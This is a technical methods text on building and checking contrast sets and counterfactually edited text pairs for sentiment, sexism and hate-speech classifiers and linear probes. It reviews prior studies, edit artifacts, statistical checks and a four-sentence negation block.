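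Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast sets, since they know best which abilities it should test. They first list the phenomena that matter, then choose examples from the test set, called pivots, and edit them according to the list. For film reviews, the edited text had to remain coherent and factually consistent. The edits should involve the same kinds of difficulty as the original test set, not new ones. They should also stay out of the training data, because a classifier could learn patterns introduced by the editing.

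Editors write the pairs without using a classifier. An editor who sees a model's answers tends to target that model's particular weaknesses, which makes the test unfair for comparing models. Tuning pairs against a probe at one layer would likewise make them unfair for comparing layers. Gardner and colleagues do allow checking a model's answers on a handful of early edits to decide which phenomena are worth the effort, provided that this stays separate from the actual writing.

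"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" estimates that writing a contrast set of roughly 1,000 items takes about a person-week for many common datasets. Film reviews took longer. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking edits of 588 reviews from the validation and test sets of Kaushik and colleagues, or about seven minutes per review. At that rate, 1,000 reviews would take around 119 hours.

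BERT was 84.2% accurate on these edits, nearly ten points below its score on the original test reviews. Researchers who had not written the edits labelled a sample of at least 100 pairs and agreed with 94.3% of the original labels and 93.9% of the new ones, which suggests that the edited reviews were not simply harder or badly labelled.

The expert edits also seem to be harder for BERT than the crowd workers' edits. In the earlier study, BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews scored 93.2% on original test reviews and 88.3% on the crowd's versions. With the same setup, it scored about the same on the originals but about four points lower on the experts' versions than on the crowd's.

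### Why a fluent edit often replaces the cue word

One of the reviews that Gardner and colleagues edited concerns a film by a director named Park. The original is negative and the edited version is positive. Both grant him ambition and vision, and both mention offbeat humour. The main changes are these:

| | Original, negative | Edited, positive |
|---|---|---|
| Park's effort | "add up to so very little" | "come to fruition" |
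| The premise | "promising" | "perfect" |
| The gags | "copious" | "hilarious" |
| The audience | "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" | "creates a deep connection" |

The edited text reads naturally and its label is clearly right, but a classifier can get both versions right by adding points for "perfect" and "hilarious" and subtracting them for "fails" and "miserably", without relating any word to another. The edit changes the cue words and the judgement together, so it moves the text diagonally in the two-by-two table, from one cell where they agree to the other. The two cells where they disagree stay empty.

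Making the edit smaller doesn't solve the problem. In another pair from the same collection, only two of the 35 words change, "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy", but they are among the words that best indicate the verdict. An instruction to change as little as possible even encourages such swaps, because the smallest edit that reverses a judgement is often to replace the word that expresses it.

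A matched-vocabulary pair has to rearrange or reframe the judgement instead:

- "The premise is charming but the film fails miserably, if you ask me."
- "The premise fails miserably but the film is charming, if you ask me."

These invented sentences contain the same words and end the same way. A classifier has to connect "charming" and "fails" with the right noun to tell them apart.

Some crowd edits keep the cue. Kaushik and colleagues found eight common patterns in their workers' edits, one of which is recasting a fact as a hope. For example, one worker changed a claim that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic" to say that it "is supposed to be fantastic". Other edits keep only some of the cues. One put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?", but also changed "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing". A researcher can therefore extract a useful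 subset from existing CAD by keeping only the pairs in which both versions contain the same words from a sentiment word list, but will need to recheck the subset's labels.

### Edited hate speech

The largest set of this kind for abusive language comes from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Twenty trained annotators, paid £16 an hour, produced 41,255 entries in four rounds. In each round they wrote texts meant to fool a hate-speech classifier, which the researchers retrained between rounds. In rounds two to four, about half of the entries (about 15,000) were perturbations, meaning edits of these texts that reverse the label.

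The annotators wrote the perturbations without feedback from the classifier, as Gardner and colleagues advise. But the texts they edited had been written to try to fool a classifier, so the pairs may still over-represent that model's weaknesses.

Their guidance had four points. An edited entry had to be realistic, clearly meet the definition of its new label, and add variety to the dataset. The change was to be as small as possible while still meeting those demands, so realism and a clear label took priority over a small edit. Vidgen and colleagues describe four common strategies, which differ in the vocabulary they preserve:

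| Strategy | Example | Name of the group | Words of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target | "black people" becomes "the local council" | removed | kept |
| Change the sentiment | "It's wonderful having gay people round here" | kept | replaced |
| Negate the attack | "Muslims are not a threat to the UK" | kept | kept |
| Quote or comment on hate | an attack quoted in order to condemn it | kept | kept |

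A probe that only detects group names can still classify pairs correctly when the edit changes the target, and one that only detects insults can do so when the edit changes the sentiment. Negation and quotation edits keep both the group names and the insults, so they come closest to producing pairs with matched vocabulary. When this data is used to test a probe, it is better to report results separately for each editing strategy, because an overall average could hide complete failure on the negation and quotation pairs, which matter most.

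The label also needs attention because it records hate against groups. The "Not Hate" class deliberately includes insults aimed at individuals, such as calling someone "a complete joke", which are toxic under Perspective's definition. A researcher has to relabel the pairs for toxicity before using them on a toxicity probe, or the test will count correct answers as false alarms.

A second annotator checked each perturbation, and an expert reviewed any that the checker marked as wrong or unrealistic. After completing the paper, Vidgen and colleagues noticed that 18 perturbations, about one in 800, had the same label as the original, and they left these in the dataset. This count covers only pairs with identical recorded labels, so it may miss other labels that are wrong.

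During round two, the researchers also found that some annotators had reused one sentence frame with different group names. This made the entries easy to classify, so they banned templates. A classifier also did substantially worse on entries from annotators whose work was not in its training data. From then on, about half of each test set came from annotators absent from the training data.

### Language models as editors

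Writing thousands of edits by hand is slow, and researchers were trying to automate it before the current generation of models. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compares human edits of sexist and hateful texts with those of three systems: Polyjuice, a rewriting tool built on GPT-2; Flan-T5, an open model that follows instructions; and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The human edits of hate speech came from Vidgen and colleagues.

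People changed an average of 2.4 tokens for sexism and 6.7 for hate speech, while ChatGPT changed 11.6 and 14.5. Given "I do not like female engineering teachers", ChatGPT replied with a sentence about having no preference for female or male ones. This reverses the label, but it is closer to a new sentence than an edit. Polyjuice and Flan-T5 changed fewer than three tokens on average, but often without reversing the label. For example, Flan-T5 turned the claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into the claim that men are less willing, which is still a stereotype.

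To count such failures, two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each system for each task without seeing the originals. ChatGPT failed to reverse the label in 14% of its edits for sexism and 42% for hate speech. The failure rates across all systems were 57% and 70%, which implies that Polyjuice and Flan-T5 together failed about four times in five. Human edits also made the best training data for hate speech, though a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best for sexism. In the same year, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, found language models promising for most tasks but weaker on complex ones, such as extracting relations between named entities.

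Later open models still made many errors. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edit film-review sentences with two prompting methods. Human annotators found that 42% to 73% of the edits had reversed the sentiment, depending on the model and method. Each figure is based on only 45 edits, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank the models. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

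Both prompting methods would have a drawback for probe tests even at a higher success rate, because they direct the model to the lexical cues that a matched-vocabulary edit must leave unchanged. One asks the model to find the key words in a text and use them to guide the edit. The other asks it to identify relevant features, find the words linked to them, and change those words.

*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) examines how small models reverse a judgement internally. GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B were given a sentence such as "This movie is good" and the beginning of a negative version. A model could complete the negative version with an antonym ("This movie is bad") or, if the prompt already included "not", repeat the original word ("This movie is not good").

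Nguyen and colleagues found two competing processes in GPT-2. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, copy the original word "good" forward. Others carry the requested label, "Negative", and help produce the antonym. Copying hinders an antonym swap, but an edit with "not" requires it. When they amplified a single head that carries the label, GPT-2's success rate on real review sentences rose from below 50% to above 90%, and the size of its edits changed by less than 10%.

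They note that larger models can reverse sentiment well without such help. For a probe test, the prompt should still specify how to reverse the sentiment, because a model asked only for a minimal reversal may swap in an antonym. The prompt can list the words to keep and name a construction to use, such as a disappointed expectation. A short program can then check whether the edit kept those words.

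### Checking a model's edits with another model

Studies of automatic editing usually report three measurements. *iFlip* (2026) uses the label flip rate (the share of edits that change a classifier's prediction), the similarity between the sentence embeddings of the original and edited texts, and the perplexity of the edited text under GPT-2. These are easy to calculate, but the flip rate doesn't measure whether the correct label changed, and an edit can change the prediction without changing that label.

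Wang and colleagues tested whether such predictions can replace human judgement, using 15 models as judges. Even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human rate by 22.78 percentage points on average. For film-review sentences, the judges counted more reversals than people did for nine of the ten combinations of model and method. For example, people found that 62% of the smallest Qwen model's edits under one method had reversed the sentiment, compared with about 86% when the model judged its own edits. (The study describes its published gaps as the judge's rate minus the human rate, but that would put some rates above 100%, so the gaps must be human minus judge.) The judges that agreed best with people came from a different family than the model that made the edits and had no extra training on the dataset.

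Errors of this size would spoil a probe test. If 40% of the edits in a set of pairs failed to reverse the label, a perfect probe would rank the other 60% of pairs correctly, but would get only about half of the remaining pairs right, by chance. Its pair accuracy would be about 80%, and the missing 20 points would look like a fault in the probe. Keeping only the edits that change the probe's own prediction would be worse, because it would remove the pairs on which the probe fails.

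### Choosing an editor

The published figures come from different tasks and years, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Editor | Cost | Size of edits | Fluency | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, film reviews | $0.65 and about 5 minutes each | two workers' changes overlapped by 25.5% | instructions required coherence | researchers rejected about 2% |
| Experts, film reviews | about 7 minutes each, with checking | small, by the experts' judgement | instructions required coherence and factual consistency | other experts agreed with 93.9% of labels |
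| Trained annotators, hate speech | £16 an hour | 6.7 tokens on average | checkers could flag unrealistic text | 18 identical labels in about 15,000 pairs |
| Language models | little writing, much checking | ChatGPT in 2023: 11.6 or 14.5 tokens | usually measured by perplexity | ChatGPT in 2023: 14% or 42%; open models from 2024: 27% to 58% |

Fluency is the hardest to compare, because people judged the human edits, while perplexity measures only how predictable a text is. A friendly sentence with an unexpected swear word may score badly on perplexity even though it sounds natural.

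Model-written edits can save time even when many of them fail. Suppose 60% of a model's edits work and two readers each spend a minute on every edit. Getting 100 good edits then means checking about 167, which takes about five and a half hours in total. If people write the 100 edits at five minutes each, with the same checking, the work takes nearly twelve hours. But the model's edits that pass the check probably include too many obvious antonym swaps, which are the easiest to get right and the least useful here. A sensible approach is for a model to draft several versions and a person to choose or rewrite one that keeps the cue word.

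### A protocol for probe tests

The following procedure combines the two methods and adds a requirement to keep the cue word.

1. Choose the pivots. Draw them at random from texts that the probe has not seen in training, with equal numbers for each label, before looking at any of the probe's scores. For toxicity, choose half with swear words and half without, since a purely random sample will contain very little friendly swearing or clean hostility.

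2. List the phenomena. For sentiment, the list might include negation, disappointed expectations and someone else's opinion that the author rejects. For toxicity, it might include negated attacks, quoted attacks and friendly profanity. Set a quota for each, and record which one every edit uses. When Gardner and colleagues did this for a dataset about the order of events, they could see that the model handled 66.5% of edits to the order of mention correctly, but only 60.0% of edits to words such as "before" and "once".

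3. Edit without consulting the probe. For each pivot, write one version that keeps the cue word and reverses the concept, and one that removes the cue word and preserves the concept. Use several editors and avoid sentence templates. If some pairs will serve as training data, test on pairs by editors who wrote none of them.

4. Relabel blind. Shuffle all the texts and give them to at least two readers who did not write them. The readers should see one text at a time, without its original or its intended label. A model from an unrelated family can sort out obvious failures first, but people should decide the labels of everything that stays in the test.

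5. Measure the edits. The token edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. It is 4 for the two sentences about the charming film and the charming premise, and only 1 for "The film is charming" and "The film is tedious". Yet the first pair keeps every word and the second replaces the cue. Record the share of cue words that survive alongside the distance, and use the distance mainly to find edits that have become new texts.

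6. Discard pairs on which the readers disagree, pairs that sound unnatural, and pairs in which the topic or the person addressed has changed. Where the readers agree that a planned reversal left the concept as it was but changed the cue word, move the pair to the matched-meaning set. Keep a count of the discarded pairs for each phenomenon, because if most of the friendly profanity has gone, the remaining test says little about false alarms.

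## Checking human-written edits for leftover cues

Even when every pair in a dataset is sound, the edits can contain cues that predict the labels. Suppose editors repeatedly make hostile comments friendly by inserting "not". Each edit may be small, natural and correctly labelled, but a classifier that treats "not" as a sign of friendliness will get most pairs right. Such a habit is an edit artifact, a regularity in how people or models edit texts that predicts the label without expressing the concept.

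Habits like this are common because editors have to make small changes, and few small changes reverse a label. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, counted these habits in three collections of human edits. They compared each text with its edited version and looked up the added and deleted words in word lists to categorize the edit. They checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the automatic category was right for 89.

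| Words added or deleted | Film reviews | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative words | 98% | 18% | 55% |
| Gender words | 11% | 79% | 21% |
| Slurs and hateful terms for groups | 3% | 15% | 23% |
| Negation | 75% | 10% | 16% |
| Hedging words | 39% | 1% | 13% |

Most columns add up to more than 100% because one edit can involve several kinds of word, especially in long film reviews. In the sexism data, about four in five edits change a gender word. A classifier could do well on those pairs by checking whether a text mentions women.

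### What a linear classifier learns from incomplete edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a simple linear model to show how such habits affect a classifier trained on the edits. Each text has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features. Robust features have the same relationship to the label everywhere. Spurious features, such as the topic, predict the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Each feature is the label multiplied by a fixed strength μ, plus random noise with a variance of 1:

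x = yμ + noise

The classifier predicts y with a weighted sum of the features, and least squares sets the weights:

w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

In this model's solution, each feature's weight is its strength divided by the sum of 1 and the squared strengths of all features that predict the label.

Suppose toxicity has two robust features, insults with a strength of 0.6 and threats with a strength of 0.8, and one spurious feature, topic, with a strength of 1. The squared strengths add up to 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 2, so training on the original texts gives weights of 0.6/3 for insults, 0.8/3 for threats and 1/3 for topic. The topic gets the largest weight because nothing in the original data distinguishes it from a robust feature.

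A complete edit reverses both robust features, insults and threats, and leaves the topic unchanged. Each text now appears in two versions with the same topic and opposite labels, so the topic no longer predicts the label and its weight falls to zero. The weights for insults and threats become 0.6/2 and 0.8/2, the same as in a classifier trained only on the robust features.

Suppose the editors only add or remove insults. The two texts in each pair then have the same level of threat, just as they have the same topic. The classifier gives both threat and topic a weight of zero, even though threats are good evidence of hostility. The table also shows each classifier's accuracy in a new setting where the topic is unrelated to the label.

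| Training data | Weight of insults | Weight of threats | Weight of topic | Accuracy in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 76% |
| Both robust features edited | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 84% |
| Only insults edited | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| Only threats edited | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 79% |

Editing only the stronger feature is better than not editing at all, but editing only the weaker one is worse. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the robust classifier's score. Without edits, this error is 1/6. They conclude that incomplete edits are worse than none when a, the summed squared strength of the edited features, is below about 0.767.

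However, their proof mistakenly treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated, although both depend on the label. With the correlation included, the error is (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), which is greater than 1/6 only when a is below 1/2. A weaker conclusion still holds, that incomplete edits are harmful when they cover less than half of the robust signal, as measured by a.

A difference-in-means vector built from such pairs has the same gap: if the editors change only insults, it contains nothing about threats.

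### Incomplete edits in real data

Joshi and He tested the idea on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For a premise in which two children are eating pizza, an editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". A classifier trained only on edits that change verbs may not learn to use the numbers.

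They sorted existing crowd edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline used the same number of unedited examples. The table shows percentage accuracy on test pairs of four types, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Number words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
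| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on word swaps or insertions improved results on the same type of edit but worsened them on the other types. Training on insertions lowered the negation score by 14 points, though that test had only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category includes many kinds of change.

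The harm depends on how much of the training data consists of edits. When Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edits, the model trained with insertions matched the baseline on negation at 77.3% and did slightly better on word swaps. In their experiment on yes-or-no questions about a passage, with 683 edits among 9,427 examples, training on word swaps improved accuracy on every other type of edit, while training on negation edits slightly reduced it on word swaps and phrase replacements.

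When Joshi and He used more types of edit but kept the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on natural language inference examples from other sources rose. Adding more edits in the usual mixture of types did not work as well. Above about 2,000 examples, unedited data gave better results, which suggests that the crowd workers kept making the same kinds of edit.

The edits also strengthened a cue that was already in the data. Most hypotheses containing "no" or "not" were contradictions in the original data, and the edits increased that proportion. On examples with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on the unedited data and 55.7% after training on the edited data.

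Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already found a similar problem. Models trained on 8,300 examples of the edited inference data did no better on text from other sources than models trained on equally large samples of unedited data. On a negation test, they did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Because minimal edits repeat most of a text, the edited set contained only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited one.

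### The argument from noise

The film-review results in the previous section were more favourable, since edited data improved accuracy on most outside texts. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on how well a classifier can measure the features that matter.

In their model, a causal feature x₁ determines the label, and a non-causal feature x₂ shares a hidden cause with x₁. For film reviews, x₁ could be the expressed verdict and x₂ a genre word such as "horror", and a low budget could influence both. Linear regression gives x₂ no weight if the classifier measures x₁ perfectly, but if the measurement is noisy, x₂ becomes useful as indirect evidence about x₁.

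With every coefficient and variance in the model set to 1, perfect measurement gives weights of 1 and 0. Adding noise of variance 1 to x₁ changes them to 0.6 and 0.2, and noise of variance 10 changes them to about 0.13 and 0.43. Noise on x₂ works in the opposite direction. With noise of variance 1 on both features, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data resembles a classifier with noisy measurements, because it represents the verdict imperfectly. Edits make the same genre word appear with both labels, so the word no longer provides indirect evidence of the verdict. The researchers also consider the case where the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the wording. The classifier then uses x₂ even without measurement noise, but editing still breaks the link between x₂ and the label in the same way.

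The model predicts that replacing the edited passages with random words should reduce accuracy on outside data, while replacing the unedited passages should do less harm or even help. Kaushik and colleagues made these replacements in the training reviews and tested the classifiers on intact reviews. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced every word in the edited or unedited passages.

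| Classifier | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | edited | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | unedited | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Comparing the two kinds of replacement supports the theory for both classifiers. On Yelp, only the SVM, which counts words, actually improved, and BERT still lost 13.6 points. The pattern did not appear when the researchers chose passages by a network's attention weights or by gradients instead of using the passages people had edited.

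They also replaced the human editors with four automatic systems that rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment. An SVM trained on human edits reached 85.6% on Yelp, compared with 81.9% for the same amount of unedited data and 67.8% to 81.3% for the automatic rewrites. These systems predate current language models, so the comparison doesn't show how well automatic editing would work today.

The replacement experiment shows that people edit the passages containing evidence of sentiment that also applies in other kinds of text, but it doesn't show that a classifier has to understand those passages. "Excellent" is good evidence in both film and restaurant reviews, so a detector of sentiment words could produce the same results.

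In both accounts, editing removes the influence of whatever stays the same in a pair. The argument from noise assumes a single causal feature that editors always change, so no edit can be incomplete. Joshi and He allow for several robust features, some of which editors leave alone. Differences in how complete the edits are may explain part of the gap between the tasks. A long review usually receives several changes at once, covering much of the evidence for its verdict, while an edit to a one-sentence hypothesis may change only a verb.

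### Sexism, hate speech and harmless mentions of groups

Toxicity data has a further complication, because the words that editors change often name a group of people. In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to edit sexist tweets and statements from psychological questionnaires until they were no longer sexist. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". The workers produced 2,247 edits of 1,303 messages. Other workers checked the edits, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist.

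All of these edits turn sexist texts into non-sexist ones, so any habit in the workers' writing predicts the label "not sexist". Samory and colleagues limited the problem by using edits for only half of the non-sexist training texts. This prevents a classifier from treating the workers' style as the only sign of the label, but the style still predicts the label because no sexist text contains it.

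A logistic regression on word counts shows how this can affect a classifier. After Samory and colleagues added the edits, the weight of "people" as a sign of a non-sexist text grew from 1.11 to 1.77, and "kid" and "person" joined the five strongest signs. "Women" joined the strongest signs of sexism. They see this as progress, because the earlier list had included "kat", the name of a television personality who was the target of many insults. But we would also expect these changes if workers often replaced "women" with "people", and they would push the classifier toward labeling a harmless sentence about women as sexist.

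Gender words were already a strong cue before any editing. Samory and colleagues took one set of tweets, with its earlier labels, and flagged every text that contained a gender word. This rule reached a macro F1 of 73%, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are correctly flagged with the share of positive texts that are found.

In the 2021 study by Sen and colleagues, replacing some of the original training texts with edits raised BERT's macro F1 on data from other sources from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. Scores on data from the original sources fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech.

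The follow-up, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), examined the errors. It used the sexism edits of Samory and colleagues and the hate-speech edits of Vidgen and colleagues. One test used harmful and harmless posts from outside these datasets, all containing gender words or identity terms. The other used HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases, but for sexism it included only the cases about women. The table gives the results for BERT.

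| Test | Training data | Macro F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, outside posts | originals | 0.57 | 16% | 64% |
| | with edits | 0.65 | 37% | 33% |
| Hate speech, outside posts | originals | 0.60 | 36% | 44% |
| | with edits | 0.65 | 43% | 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | originals | 0.49 | 32% | 57% |
| | with edits | 0.53 | 49% | 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | originals | 0.67 | 24% | 35% |
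| | with edits | 0.88 | 8% | 13% |

Macro F1 rises in all four comparisons, but in three of them the model also flags more harmless texts. On the outside posts about gender, the share of harmless posts flagged rises from 16% to 37%, or about 220 more false alarms among 1,046 posts.

Some of this could come from a change in threshold, since the models trained with edits flag more texts of both kinds. The average of the two error rates, which allows for that, falls from 40% to 35% for sexism in the outside posts, so the edits helped the model separate the classes. For sexism in HateCheck, the average is 44.5% without edits and 45% with them, so the higher F1 there comes from flagging more texts in a test where 373 of the 509 cases are sexist.

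The exception is hate speech in HateCheck, where both errors fall sharply. Sen and colleagues suggest that the variety of the edits may be the reason. More than half of the hate-speech edits change positive or negative words, so the training data includes friendly statements about the same groups. The model trained only on originals flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", while the model also trained on edits classified them correctly.

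They also trained separate models on different kinds of edit. On HateCheck, the models trained on edits to gender words or identity terms produced the most false alarms in both tasks. For hate speech, training on a balanced mixture of those edits and others, such as inserted negations, reduced the false alarms without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on the outside posts. The HateCheck result fits the linear model, in which a classifier gives less weight to any evidence that the editors never change.

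### Four checks on a set of pairs

A researcher can look for edit artifacts before running a probe. In an invented toxicity set of 200 pairs, for example, editors made 100 hostile comments friendly and 100 friendly comments hostile. All 400 texts contain "damn", so the cue word appears in 200 hostile and 200 friendly texts.

One check is to train a logistic regression on word counts from some editors' revised texts and test it on those of other editors. In a balanced set, accuracy well above 50% means vocabulary predicts the label. The film reviews from the previous section fail this check badly, since an SVM trained and tested on revised reviews scored 91.2%.

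Part of that 91.2% comes from words the editors left unchanged. If "horror" mostly appeared in negative originals and the editors kept it, it now mostly appears in positive revisions. This reversed cue disappears when the originals and revisions are combined, so the check needs repeating on the combined set. The film reviews fail that check too. Each pair must stay together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier may train on a near copy of a test item with the opposite label and score below 50%, which could hide a real cue.

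This check doesn't work when all edits have the same label, as in the sexism data. Researchers can instead train a classifier to distinguish edited non-sexist texts from unedited ones. If it succeeds, the editing has left cues that would also help to predict the label.

**A test for each word.** In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for whether a word occurs with one label more often than chance allows:

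z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of texts containing the word, p̂ is the share of them with the label being tested, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 0.5 for two equally common labels. Because they test every word in the vocabulary, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 words, two labels and a significance level of 0.01, z must be above about 4.42 for a word in the invented set to be significant.

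| Word | Hostile texts | Friendly texts | z for the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| damn | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| not | 12 | 48 | 4.65 |
| idiot | 33 | 3 | 5.00 |
| please | 1 | 9 | 2.53 |

"Not" and "idiot" fail the test. "Please" passes, even though 90% of its uses are friendly, because ten texts are too few to rule out chance. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, but the two texts in a pair are not. A more sensitive version counts only the pairs in which the word appears in exactly one member. Suppose "not" appears in both members of 12 pairs and only in the friendly member of 36 others. This version leaves out the 12 pairs, and z rises to 6.

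Weak associations between words and labels can also affect a model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained for natural language inference. On average, words with high z scores raised the probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low z scores did. The high-scoring words included ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which an editor reading the data would hardly notice.

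Comparing the lengths of the two texts in each pair shows whether length alone predicts which one is hostile. Suppose the friendly text is longer in 130 of 200 pairs, the hostile text is longer in 40, and the two are equally long in 30. Labeling the shorter text as hostile, and guessing when the lengths are equal, would be right in 145 pairs on average, or 72.5%. A probe with a pair accuracy of 75% on this set would therefore provide very little evidence that it responds to meaning.

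Edit distance can show whether the edits that make comments hostile differ from those that make them friendly. If making a comment hostile typically takes two changed words and making one friendly takes five, the editors are probably adding an insult in the first case and rewriting the sentence in the second. Results for the two directions should then be reported separately. Within a pair, the distance is the same in both directions, so it doesn't identify the hostile member.

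One check is to train a classifier on only the words that differ between the two members of each pair. If an editor only deleted words, one member has none left, and the classifier can use that as a cue too. In the invented set, "not" appears only in the friendly member of 36 pairs, and "idiot" appears only in the hostile member of 30 other pairs. Two rules, that "not" means friendly and "idiot" means hostile, classify these 66 pairs correctly. Guessing gets half of the remaining 134 right, for a total of 133 out of 200, or 66.5%. A trained classifier would probably find more such rules.

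An experiment by Kaushik and colleagues comes close to this check. They replaced all the unedited words in the training reviews with random ones, so that only the edited passages carried information about sentiment. The SVM, which only counts words, still reached about 78% on film reviews and 81.4% on Yelp. It therefore needed little besides the edited words, so those pairs are a poor test of whether a probe relates words to their context.

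The same checks work on edits written by language models. The automatic-editing studies described earlier measured label flips, similarity and perplexity, which would not reveal that a model had inserted "not" into every second text. It is best to treat a model with one prompt as one editor, so that the test set includes edits from other models or prompts.

### Repairing a set that fails

The most direct repair is to write pairs in which the cue predicts the opposite label. The invented set needs 36 pairs with "not" only in the hostile member, such as "You're damn well not welcome here" beside "You're damn well welcome here". It also needs 30 pairs with "idiot" only in the friendly member, such as "I was a damn idiot to doubt you" beside "I was damn right to doubt you." "Not" then appears in 48 hostile and 48 friendly texts, and "idiot" in 33 of each, so the two rules get as many pairs wrong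 as right.

The new pairs may contain new cues, so the researcher has to run all four checks again on the enlarged set of 266 pairs. Deleting the failing pairs is quicker, but it would remove a third of the original set and could leave too few examples of negation. Deleting the cue words from the texts is worse, because a text without "not" may need a different label.

The way to fix cues from identity terms is to include both harmful and harmless texts about each group, in the originals as well as the edits. If an editor makes a harmful text harmless by replacing "women" with "people", the word "women" appears only in the harmful version, whereas changing the claim about women keeps the word in both. The quotas in the editing protocol can also cover these kinds of change, so that no single kind dominates.

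If a cue is still unbalanced after these repairs, the researcher can report the probe's accuracy separately for pairs where the cue points the right way and pairs where it points the wrong way. A probe that ranks 95% of the first group correctly and 20% of the second is following the cue, even if its average is respectable because most pairs are in the first group. When the pairs are used for training, the experiment with 10% edits suggests that mixing them with many more unedited texts also reduces the risk of the probe learning the cue.

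## Building negation, sarcasm and irony pairs for sentiment probes

In the invented toxicity set of the previous section, "not" predicted the label because editors had used it mostly to make comments friendly. A negation test for sentiment can easily have the same fault. "The film is good" and "The film is not good" differ by only one word, but a classifier can label both correctly by treating "not" as a negative word. Adding "The film is bad" and "The film is not bad" removes this shortcut.

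### The four-sentence block

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | "The film is good" (favourable) | "The film is not good" (unfavourable) |
| "bad" | "The film is bad" (unfavourable) | "The film is not bad" (favourable) |

A word-only classifier adds up one weight per word and predicts "favourable" when the total is above zero. Let g, b and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", and let c be everything the four sentences share, which is the weights of "the", "film" and "is" plus the offset. Labelling all four sentences correctly requires four inequalities:

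c + g > 0

c + g + n < 0

c + b < 0

c + b + n > 0

Adding the top and bottom lines gives 2c + g + b + n > 0, but adding the two middle lines gives 2c + g + b + n < 0, so no set of weights works. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the threshold is part of c. The result also holds for TF-IDF weights as long as "good" and "bad" are equally common, as they are in a set made of complete blocks.

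The two sentences with "good" impose only the top two inequalities, which c = 0, g = 1 and n = −2 satisfy, giving scores of 1 and −1. If b = −1, the classifier also gets "The film is bad" right and fails only on "The film is not bad", which scores −3. A word-only classifier can therefore reach 75% accuracy on complete blocks, but no more. Its pair accuracy is at most 50%, because it needs a negative n to rank "good" above "not good" and a positive n to rank "not bad" above "bad".

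The proof also applies to a linear probe if, at the probe's layer, "not" shifts the activation by the same vector whatever the adjective. The probe's score is then a sum of the same form, so it must get at least one of the four sentences wrong. If a linear probe labels all four correctly, the model must have combined "not" with the adjective by that layer.

The same applies to difference-in-means vectors. Subtracting the mean activation of the two unfavourable sentences from that of the two favourable ones cancels the separate effects of the adjectives and any constant shift from "not", so what remains comes from how the words combine. Subtracting "not good" from "good" alone would keep the constant shift, and the resulting "sentiment vector" could largely represent the absence of "not".

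Phrases such as "not good" still predict the label, so the blocks need many adjectives, including some absent from the probe's training data. They also need sentences that put the negation further from the adjective, such as "I wouldn't call the film good".

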